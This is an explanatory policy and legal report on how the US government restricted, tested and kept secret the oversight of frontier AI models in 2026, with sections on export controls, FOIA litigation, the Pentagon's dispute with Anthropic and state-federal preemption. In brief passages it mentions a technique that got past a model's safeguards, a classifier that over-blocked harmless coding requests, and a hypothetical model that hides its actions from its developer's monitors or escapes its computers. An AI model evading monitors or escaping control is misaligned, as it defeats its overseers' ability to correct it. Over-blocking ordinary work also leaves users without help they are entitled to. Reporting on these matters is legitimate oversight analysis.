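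On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

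Lutnick lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. The government thus turned an emergency measure against two models into continuing conditions on the company's later ones, without a published rule or a vote.

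### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

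OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began on June 26 with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objects that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. The company accepted the process because it considered this the quickest route to a wider release.

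CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said the administration had given the company a "green light", but a White House official rejected that description: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

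OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He thought government testing was good as long as it was understandable, fair and quick, and he expected the next release to go more smoothly. Some of the changes may have made GPT-5.6 safer, but the public has no way to tell.

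### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though none does so alone. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI may have agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6, but it did so two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

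Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime, and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get approval. The second criticism is more serious than the first, because applicants for an ordinary license, such as a driver's license, can at least find out the requirements.

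Unwritten standards also make favoritism easier to hide. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly lets the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, use a new model before an election, or that holds up one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

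The administration's defense starts with the order's text, which disclaims any licensing requirement. OpenAI could have declined the request without violating the order. Officials also had reasons to treat the threat as real. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the general public because of its capabilities, and a source told Axios that the government stepped in on GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Congress had set no procedure for such cases, and the voluntary framework wasn't due until August. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and another administration might have done something similar.

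But the more serious the threat, the less plausible it is that companies were free to ignore the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, came close to admitting this at a House hearing in July. He said companies now know that his office has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order (S&P Global, 2026). Participation is voluntary in the sense that the order imposes no penalty for refusing, but developers had good reason to expect one under some other law. "Licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened in June and July.

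It's an unusually shaky kind of licensing, though, because it depends on a reading of export law that a court might reject.

### What Congress had authorized

The testing agreements and the request to OpenAI needed no special statute because officials may ask companies for voluntary help. The order to Anthropic did need one, and Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the department notify a company that it needs a license for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

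Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips to China and doesn't make them public.

The letter to Anthropic went much further than earlier ones. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before tried to control an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code. The department had told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet doesn't count as exporting it. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think it lacks that power now. The regulation covers particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied to every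 foreign person.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the authorization was weak. Legislators voted for export controls, and probably few expected a commerce secretary to use that vote to cut off Americans' access to a chatbot.

Lutnick's order took effect immediately. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also stretches old statutes, but Attorney General Rob Bonta must persuade a judge before OpenAI has to change anything.

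### Who could challenge it

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, challenged it in court. The company, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, argued among other things that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. Such suits are harder than most challenges to federal agencies because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The controls also lasted less than three weeks, and courts rarely reach a final judgment that quickly.

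OpenAI had even less to appeal, because the White House had only made a request and there was no order for a judge to strike down. When no permission is required, officials can't formally refuse it, so a company has no refusal to challenge in court. An informal request can therefore leave a developer with less protection than a licensing law, which would normally require officials to give a decision and reasons for it.

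It was also unclear which official was in charge. The June order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, yet the commerce secretary imposed the controls. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken Amazon's complaint about Fable 5, although he doesn't directly oversee AI testing. White House offices handled the request to OpenAI.

Members of Congress had to write to Lutnick for details. On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent him twelve questions in a letter on the *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice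 process that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies. They requested answers by June 26 and offered to hold a classified discussion if necessary.

At the July hearing, Kessler said the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licenses, but they don't have to approve is-informed letters. He wouldn't confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of his department that assesses models.

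The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they share can lead to enforcement. CAISI's access depends on the companies' consent, so officials who use its findings to restrict models may have less information for later decisions.

Congress does have some leverage. At the July budget hearing, Kessler's bureau was asking to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should be examining the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

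The Atlantic Council proposes that Congress require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government can suspend public access to a model. The government would send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Under those rules, Lutnick could still have acted on June 12 if he had the evidence, and he would have lifted the controls before they expired. But the committees would have had his reasons by June 14, four days before the House members wrote to ask for them.

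## Do military and intelligence agencies escape outside checks?

The security agencies both judge frontier models and use them. The NSA, the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, is mainly responsible for judging them. Its director designates covered frontier models under the June 2026 security order. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is also a major AI customer.

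Agencies might favor one company or overlook a danger when they judge models, and they might use models to spy on people who never find out. Courts and Congress have some power over how agencies judge and use models, and Anthropic has won one case against the Pentagon and lost another. But outsiders know little about how the government judges models, partly because the White House has kept more secret than the order called for.

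### What the government keeps secret

There is a good reason to classify the order's cyber benchmark. Hickok (2026), a critic of the order, explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A developer will presumably learn how its own model scored, but academic researchers and journalists won't, and neither will many of the people who defend banks and power companies from hackers.

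The voluntary framework for early access is a separate document, and the order doesn't call for it to be classified. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework but wouldn't reveal the contents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). An unnamed official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

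Civilian testing became less open too. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, used to publish some of its evaluations, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. In June the press reported that the administration had told it to stop publishing them. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to two White House officials (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and wanted it to work with CAISI, but he asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible because outside researchers build on it.

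### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies.

On August 7 the group sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's science and technology office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms of participation, and the legal authority for it. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government set up with industry in July to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) expressly excludes the classified benchmark and thresholds.

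Protect Democracy asked the agencies to expedite its records request because each new model might pass through the framework before anyone outside could read it. Three weeks later, the group had received no records. The cyber director's office had replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. On September 1, the group sued in federal court in Washington. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and hand over what they could by September 30.

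The two sides then reached an agreement, and in a joint report to the court on September 15, the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs.

The reply came on October 30. The cyber director's office, writing for all four agencies, had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the index that came with the letter:

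| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national security information, and the letter warns of "grave damage to national security." Exemption 3 covers information kept secret by another statute, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

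The government seems to have a stronger case for withholding the lists of trusted partners than for withholding the framework. It argues that the lists come from AI companies' confidential customer lists, which are the sort of information Exemption 4 exists to protect. Exemption 1 applies only to records that officials have properly classified, yet in August an official had spoken of the framework as unclassified. Officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, but only under stricter rules that involve the agency's senior leadership. Exemption 5 generally doesn't let an agency withhold a final policy that it is applying to the public, and the government had shown a draft of the framework to three companies.

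The most surprising entry is the draft executive order, which the government cites as its record on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The draft predates the signed order by nine days. Neither program's statutory basis is public, though an agency can say which statute it relies on without revealing its lawyers' confidential advice, which may deserve protection.

The index inadvertently reveals the existence of messages about partners cleared for access to a covered model before its release. The messages began five weeks before the date on the framework. In July, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, a White House official had insisted that companies needed no permission. The two accounts can both be true, since the messages concern early access and not public release, but the government was evidently approving individual customers in writing.

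As of early November, no judge had ruled on the refusal. In FOIA cases, courts review the withholding afresh and the agency must justify it, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case. This gives requesters a stronger right than most people have against a security agency. But judges tend to accept a detailed and plausible statement that release would harm national security. Litigation is also slow compared with the pace of new models. Even if Protect Democracy wins, the date by which it wanted the records has already passed.

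None of the four agencies it sued is a military or intelligence agency. The NSA's secrecy about one test has extended to the paperwork of civilian offices around it, including the emails in which those offices approve a company's customers.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The public knows much more about one Pentagon contract because the supplier refused the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic held the $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. It barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts that the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" without those limits, and Anthropic refused.

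On February 27 President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would cut Anthropic off. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created mainly for compromised or hostile suppliers. The department had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and its contractors could not use them in department work.

The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is strong. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argues that a company is free to criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of something the military depends on should not keep control over its lawful uses. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but they don't elect Anthropic's executives. If each supplier could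 set its own rules for military use of its products, elected officials would have less control over the military.

The word "lawful" leaves much to the Pentagon's discretion. The main federal policy on autonomous weapons has long been a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite. In 2024, Senator Ron Wyden published a letter in which the NSA's director acknowledged buying some internet records from commercial sellers, including records of purely domestic traffic. The agency considered these purchases lawful without a warrant. An AI model could search such records for patterns in millions of people's lives, which no team of analysts could have done when Congress wrote most of the relevant law. Congress had not settled these questions when they came up in Anthropic's contract, which was a poor place to settle them.

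Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on August 27. Trump and Hegseth had also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying these actions "slim." The statute in that case refers to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary," and Lin held that a company openly enforcing its contract terms didn't fit that description. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

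The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge to the other designation. In April it refused to pause the designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, and that the company's motive didn't matter.

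That reading is so broad that the department could presumably apply the label to any frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. A later analysis, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, warns that the act may now apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

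The majority considered weighing the risks of a new technology to be Hegseth's responsibility (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The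 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

For now the appeals ruling matters more in practice, since one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of defense work. The Pentagon had to defend itself in open court, and a judge found that it had broken the law. But the courts were protecting a supplier, and a citizen who suspects that an agency is using AI to watch them usually can't get a court to rule on whether the agency broke the law. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance program because the people suing couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their own communications. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms, there would probably have been no case, and the public might not have heard about the disagreement.

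### The other checks in Washington

Congress's intelligence committees have the strongest right to information. The law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and they can question the NSA behind closed doors. But testing a commercial product before release may not count as an intelligence activity. Hickok notes that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

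The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon, including the NSA, and write an annual defense act. The act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the most advanced future AI systems and report back. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November, according to Law Street Media's *Who Doesn't Like Stephen Miller?*, so from January they will chair the committees and control most subpoenas. A chair who wants the seven-page framework will have a much better chance of getting it than Protect Democracy has had, though the White House may still resist.

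Congress also controls money, and sometimes it has more specific leverage. GOLD EAGLE depends on the 2015 cybersecurity act, which shields companies from liability when they share information about threats. That protection was due to expire on September 30, and a senior official admitted at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged." The Senate had voted in August to extend it to December 11, but the House's rival bill left out the extension. Members could have made renewal conditional on seeing the program's terms. The administration has cited the same act as a reason to keep the framework secret.

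Inspectors general work inside the agencies and can read classified files. They audit programs, investigate complaints and report to Congress. They are well suited to checking whether the NSA applies its benchmark evenly, but their independence has been weaker since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later held that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but didn't reinstate them. The defense secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an audit that involves intelligence or operational plans, as long as Congress gets an explanation. The framework is only four months old, and such audits often take a year or more.

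The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a five-member federal agency that can examine classified programs and publish its conclusions. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum. Even a full board might not help much, because its legal remit is counterterrorism. It could review a program that uses AI to find terrorists, but probably not a test of whether a chatbot can hack a bank.

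These bodies have a lot of formal power. The courts have used theirs on frontier AI, and the armed services committees have begun to. But the courts generally act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case, and the watchdogs that could act on their own initiative have lost people and protection from removal.

### What states can and can't reach

States have no general power to supervise the security agencies. Under a doctrine called intergovernmental immunity, a state can't regulate the federal government directly or single out its contractors for worse treatment. In 1920 the Supreme Court applied this even to driver's licenses, holding that Maryland couldn't convict a postal driver for driving a mail truck without a state license. California therefore couldn't require the NSA to register a benchmark or report an incident.

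State investigators have tried to get information from companies instead. In 2006 New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed phone companies to learn whether they had given customers' records to the NSA. The federal government sued to stop the investigation, arguing that it would expose state secrets. In 2008 Congress barred states from investigating communications companies over alleged help to the intelligence agencies, and a federal judge ended the remaining state inquiries on that basis. It is unclear whether a company that sells access to a chatbot would count as a communications company under that law. If it would, the law could also block a state attorney general from investigating what an AI developer had built for the NSA.

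State officials also lack the clearances to read most of the important material. Some hold clearances, but the federal government decides who gets one and what they may see. This restricts state lawmaking on civilian AI too. In the *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026), filed in the Protect Democracy case, the California state senator describes this problem with SB 813, the state's bill on recognizing independent AI auditors. The auditors might apply standards for cybersecurity and loss of control, which the federal framework reportedly also covers. Becker wanted to know whether the state's rules should incorporate the federal ones or depart from them, but no member of the legislature was allowed to read the framework. He wrote that the legislature "cannot harmonize with what it cannot see." California still enacted SB 813 in September.

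SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so a developer doesn't have to assess, for example, what would happen if the Pentagon used its model in an authorized cyberattack. The New York and Illinois laws have similar definitions and probably leave the same gap.

States can still supervise the companies that contract with these agencies, because general laws usually apply to federal contractors as they do to other businesses. A Pentagon contract doesn't excuse a developer from its duties under SB 53. If a model being prepared for the NSA escaped from the developer's computers and injured someone, the developer couldn't plausibly call that lawful federal activity. Consumer law might also help. If a company told customers that it never allowed its models to be used for mass surveillance and then secretly agreed to it, a state attorney general could argue that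 it had deceived them, though proving it might require documents the state can't get.

Whistleblowers can also alert outside overseers, but doing so is risky. Suppose a safety engineer at a San Francisco developer discovers that a model she is adapting for a classified network hides its actions from the company's monitors. California's SB 53 would protect her from retaliation by the company if she reported such a serious danger to the state's attorney general, but it couldn't protect her from federal prosecution if she revealed classified information. She could describe the model's behavior in the company's own unclassified tests, but she would have to take anything classified to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, and her protection there would depend on federal law.

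### How much of this has to be secret?

Some AI testing clearly needs to be secret. A good cyber test may include software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Even a list of what a model failed to find could reveal to a foreign intelligence service which of its own methods remain safe. The NSA knows about attacks that CAISI and private evaluators may never have heard of, so a rule that only unclassified bodies could test models would probably make the tests worse. Officials told The Daily Signal that the framework was still evolving (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026).

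But these reasons apply much more to the test than to the rules around it. Neil Chilson, who runs AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank, told the same outlet that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works." He seems right, because knowing how many days a developer has to answer the government's concerns, or which official hears an objection, helps an attacker little but helps a company new to the process a lot. The government can also keep revising the framework after publishing it, as it often does with federal rules.

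Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is harder to decide. Hackers could learn from a published list which companies had the best defensive tools and which didn't, and AI companies' competitors could learn who their customers were. The government could publish the criteria now and the names once a model is on general release, when most of the harm from disclosure would be gone. People would still get the names soon enough to notice if one president's friends were repeatedly chosen.

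Unclassified summaries of the test results are also feasible, since CAISI was publishing evaluations until this summer. A summary might report that a model crossed the threshold, describe the type of danger in general terms, and list the conditions the developer accepted. Within roughly six weeks of the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two outside groups published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. A test for the NSA will involve more secrets than a failed internal experiment, but a summary would need far less detail than those reports contained.

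Readers of a summary must trust whoever wrote it. Confidential reports to Congress would help, because members could compare the summary with the evidence. They aren't enough by themselves, as the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records showed. The intelligence committees knew about that program for years, but their members couldn't explain it to voters and so faced little pressure to stop it. A secret court also repeatedly approved it. The program became public in 2013 only because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked it. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the program lacked a proper legal basis and hadn't made a concrete difference in any terrorism investigation the board examined. Congress ended it in 2015.

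An audit by cleared outsiders is probably the best way to check a secret benchmark. If the NSA designated one company's model as covered but not a rival's, auditors from the Government Accountability Office could examine both sets of results in a secure room, then state publicly whether the agency had applied the same threshold to each, without revealing the threshold. They could also say whether officials had met the time limits and recorded their reasons. They might struggle to judge whether the threshold was set correctly, since that takes technical expertise as well as clearance, and a hostile agency could delay their access to files. Congress could require a yearly audit, with a public version, in the law authorizing the tests.

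## Can Washington stop states from overseeing frontier AI?

States can't supervise the NSA, but they can regulate the companies that build frontier models unless federal law stops them. Congress could pass such a law under its constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce, which includes selling access to a model nationwide. The president can't override state laws without Congress. Over the past year, the Trump administration has tried to hold back state AI laws without a new statute, using lawsuits, agency guidance, grant money and political pressure. By late November 2026, no court had overridden a state law as a result, though the pressure had helped stop a bill in Utah.

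### Congress and the moratorium

Congress has often displaced state law to give an industry one set of rules. When it deregulated airlines, for example, it also barred states from regulating their prices, routes and services (Mondaq, *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, 2026).

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, without adding any federal safety rules in return. The House passed the bill by one vote in May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no. Senate supporters tried to save the moratorium by tying it to broadband money and exempting child safety laws, but on July 1 senators voted 99–1 to remove it.

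That margin exaggerates the opposition. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and the measure was clearly going to lose. Still, the opposition was broad. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes preemption, counts 40 attorneys general from both parties and hundreds of legislators against the moratorium in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

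Congress has repeatedly considered limiting state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which Congress hasn't enacted. In June two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill. It would have added a requirement that large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and in exchange barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A group of 203 lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the ban. The FRONTIER Act, now before the House, would preempt state rules in narrower areas.

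### What an executive order can do

The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but it doesn't do the same for a president's instructions. President George W. Bush, for example, told state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas could refuse, because neither Congress nor the treaties involved had given the president power to compel it.

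President Trump's December 2025 preemption order doesn't claim that power. As Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, points out, it tells federal officials to take steps that might weaken state laws later. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the main ones:

- The attorney general would create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
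- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on it would lose some broadband funding.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs".
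- White House advisers would draft a preemption bill for Congress.

A leaked draft criticized California's SB 53 by name, but the signed version named only Colorado's AI Act. Bullock thought this change made it "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain" that officials would target SB 53.

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on January 9. It had filed no suits by March, partly because it was waiting for the Commerce Department's list, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). The department still hadn't published the list that spring, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

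In October Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, merged the group into a new Super Intelligence Task Force. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the task force took over the old group's staff and open matters but will focus on criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI. The department can still sue states, but it no longer has a team dedicated to doing so.

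### Agency rules

A federal regulation can override state law, just as a federal statute can, if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. But Congress gave neither the FTC nor the FCC clear power to regulate AI models, which makes it difficult for the administration to override state AI laws through either agency.

The FTC acted first, voting 2–0 on July 1 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Its argument rests on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Consumers expect accurate answers from an AI model, so a company that secretly skews the answers for ideological reasons may be deceiving them. If a state law requires the company to do this, the FTC (2026) argues, that law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with the federal ban.

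Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, explains why courts would probably disagree. The FTC Act doesn't expressly override state consumer laws. It also doesn't take over the whole field, since every state has such laws and the FTC often helps enforce them. The only remaining ground for overriding a state law is that a company can't obey both it and the act. But courts presume that Congress didn't mean to displace state law unless its purpose was clear, and the act's ban on deception is very general. Jung concludes that the FTC would need a formal rule, which takes much longer to issue than a policy statement.

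The digital rights group EFF (2026) and other civil liberties groups also object that the statement would violate the First Amendment by having the commission judge which AI answers are accurate enough. In late November the statement was still a proposal.

Even a valid FTC rule of this kind would barely affect frontier laws such as SB 53, which don't tell companies what their models should say. The FCC's disclosure standard would threaten them far more directly, but the FCC's authority is doubtful too. Congress created the FCC to regulate communications such as telephone and radio. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit struck down the FCC's attempt to bar states from requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The FCC had said it lacked authority to impose that requirement itself, so the court held that the agency couldn't forbid states from doing so.

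### The burden on interstate commerce

The dormant commerce clause, a legal doctrine, bars states from discriminating against businesses from other states, even where Congress hasn't legislated. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argues that the doctrine also bars some state AI laws because they burden the national market too heavily.

The firm's side relies on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, mainly so buyers would know they came from Arizona. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower, holding that even a law that treats everyone alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

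*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is much better for the states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Californians ate about 13% of the country's pork but produced almost none of it, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers sued and lost, and all nine justices rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its main practical effects are in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such policy choices usually belong to "the people and their elected representatives".

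*Ross* didn't end the argument completely. Most of the justices kept some version of the *Pike* test, and four wanted to let the producers try to prove that the burden was excessive. But Bullock thinks a challenge to the frontier laws would probably fail even under that test, because the Court said in *Pike* that states have long had a proper role in safety. To strike one down, a judge would have to decide that the legislature was wrong to think the law makes people safer.

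SB 53 also imposes a fairly light burden. It mostly makes AI companies publish and follow the kind of safety plans they were already writing, whereas California's pork law made producers in other states rebuild barns. Companies would have a stronger case against the powers that a state panel proposed in November, which include emergency shutdowns of dangerous models, because a California shutdown order could take a product away from customers in all fifty states.

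### Conditions on federal money

Congress can also pay states to change their laws. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. Conditions on federal funding must be clear, relate to the program's purpose and leave states a real choice. In 2012 the Court struck down a threat to withhold existing Medicaid funds from states that refused to expand the program. Those funds came to more than a tenth of a typical state's budget.

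Trump's order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which Congress created in 2021. The restriction applies to money meant for uses other than construction, such as digital training. About $21 billion of the program's money remains after states planned their construction projects, partly because the administration cut costs.

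McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, doubts that the threat to withhold broadband money is large enough to count as coercion. Even West Virginia, one of the most exposed states, would lose a one-time sum equal to about 2.8% of its annual budget. The more serious problem for the order is that Congress wrote the funding condition in *Dole*, but the broadband statute doesn't mention AI and divides the money by formula.

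The administration argues that AI increases demand for fast internet, so laws that hinder AI undermine the program. McGrail, who works for an AI safety advocacy group, replies that officials could use the same reasoning to withhold money from states with strict cryptocurrency laws, which seems right. But states might struggle to get a ruling, because the statute requires courts to uphold the agency's decisions unless there was corruption or similar misconduct.

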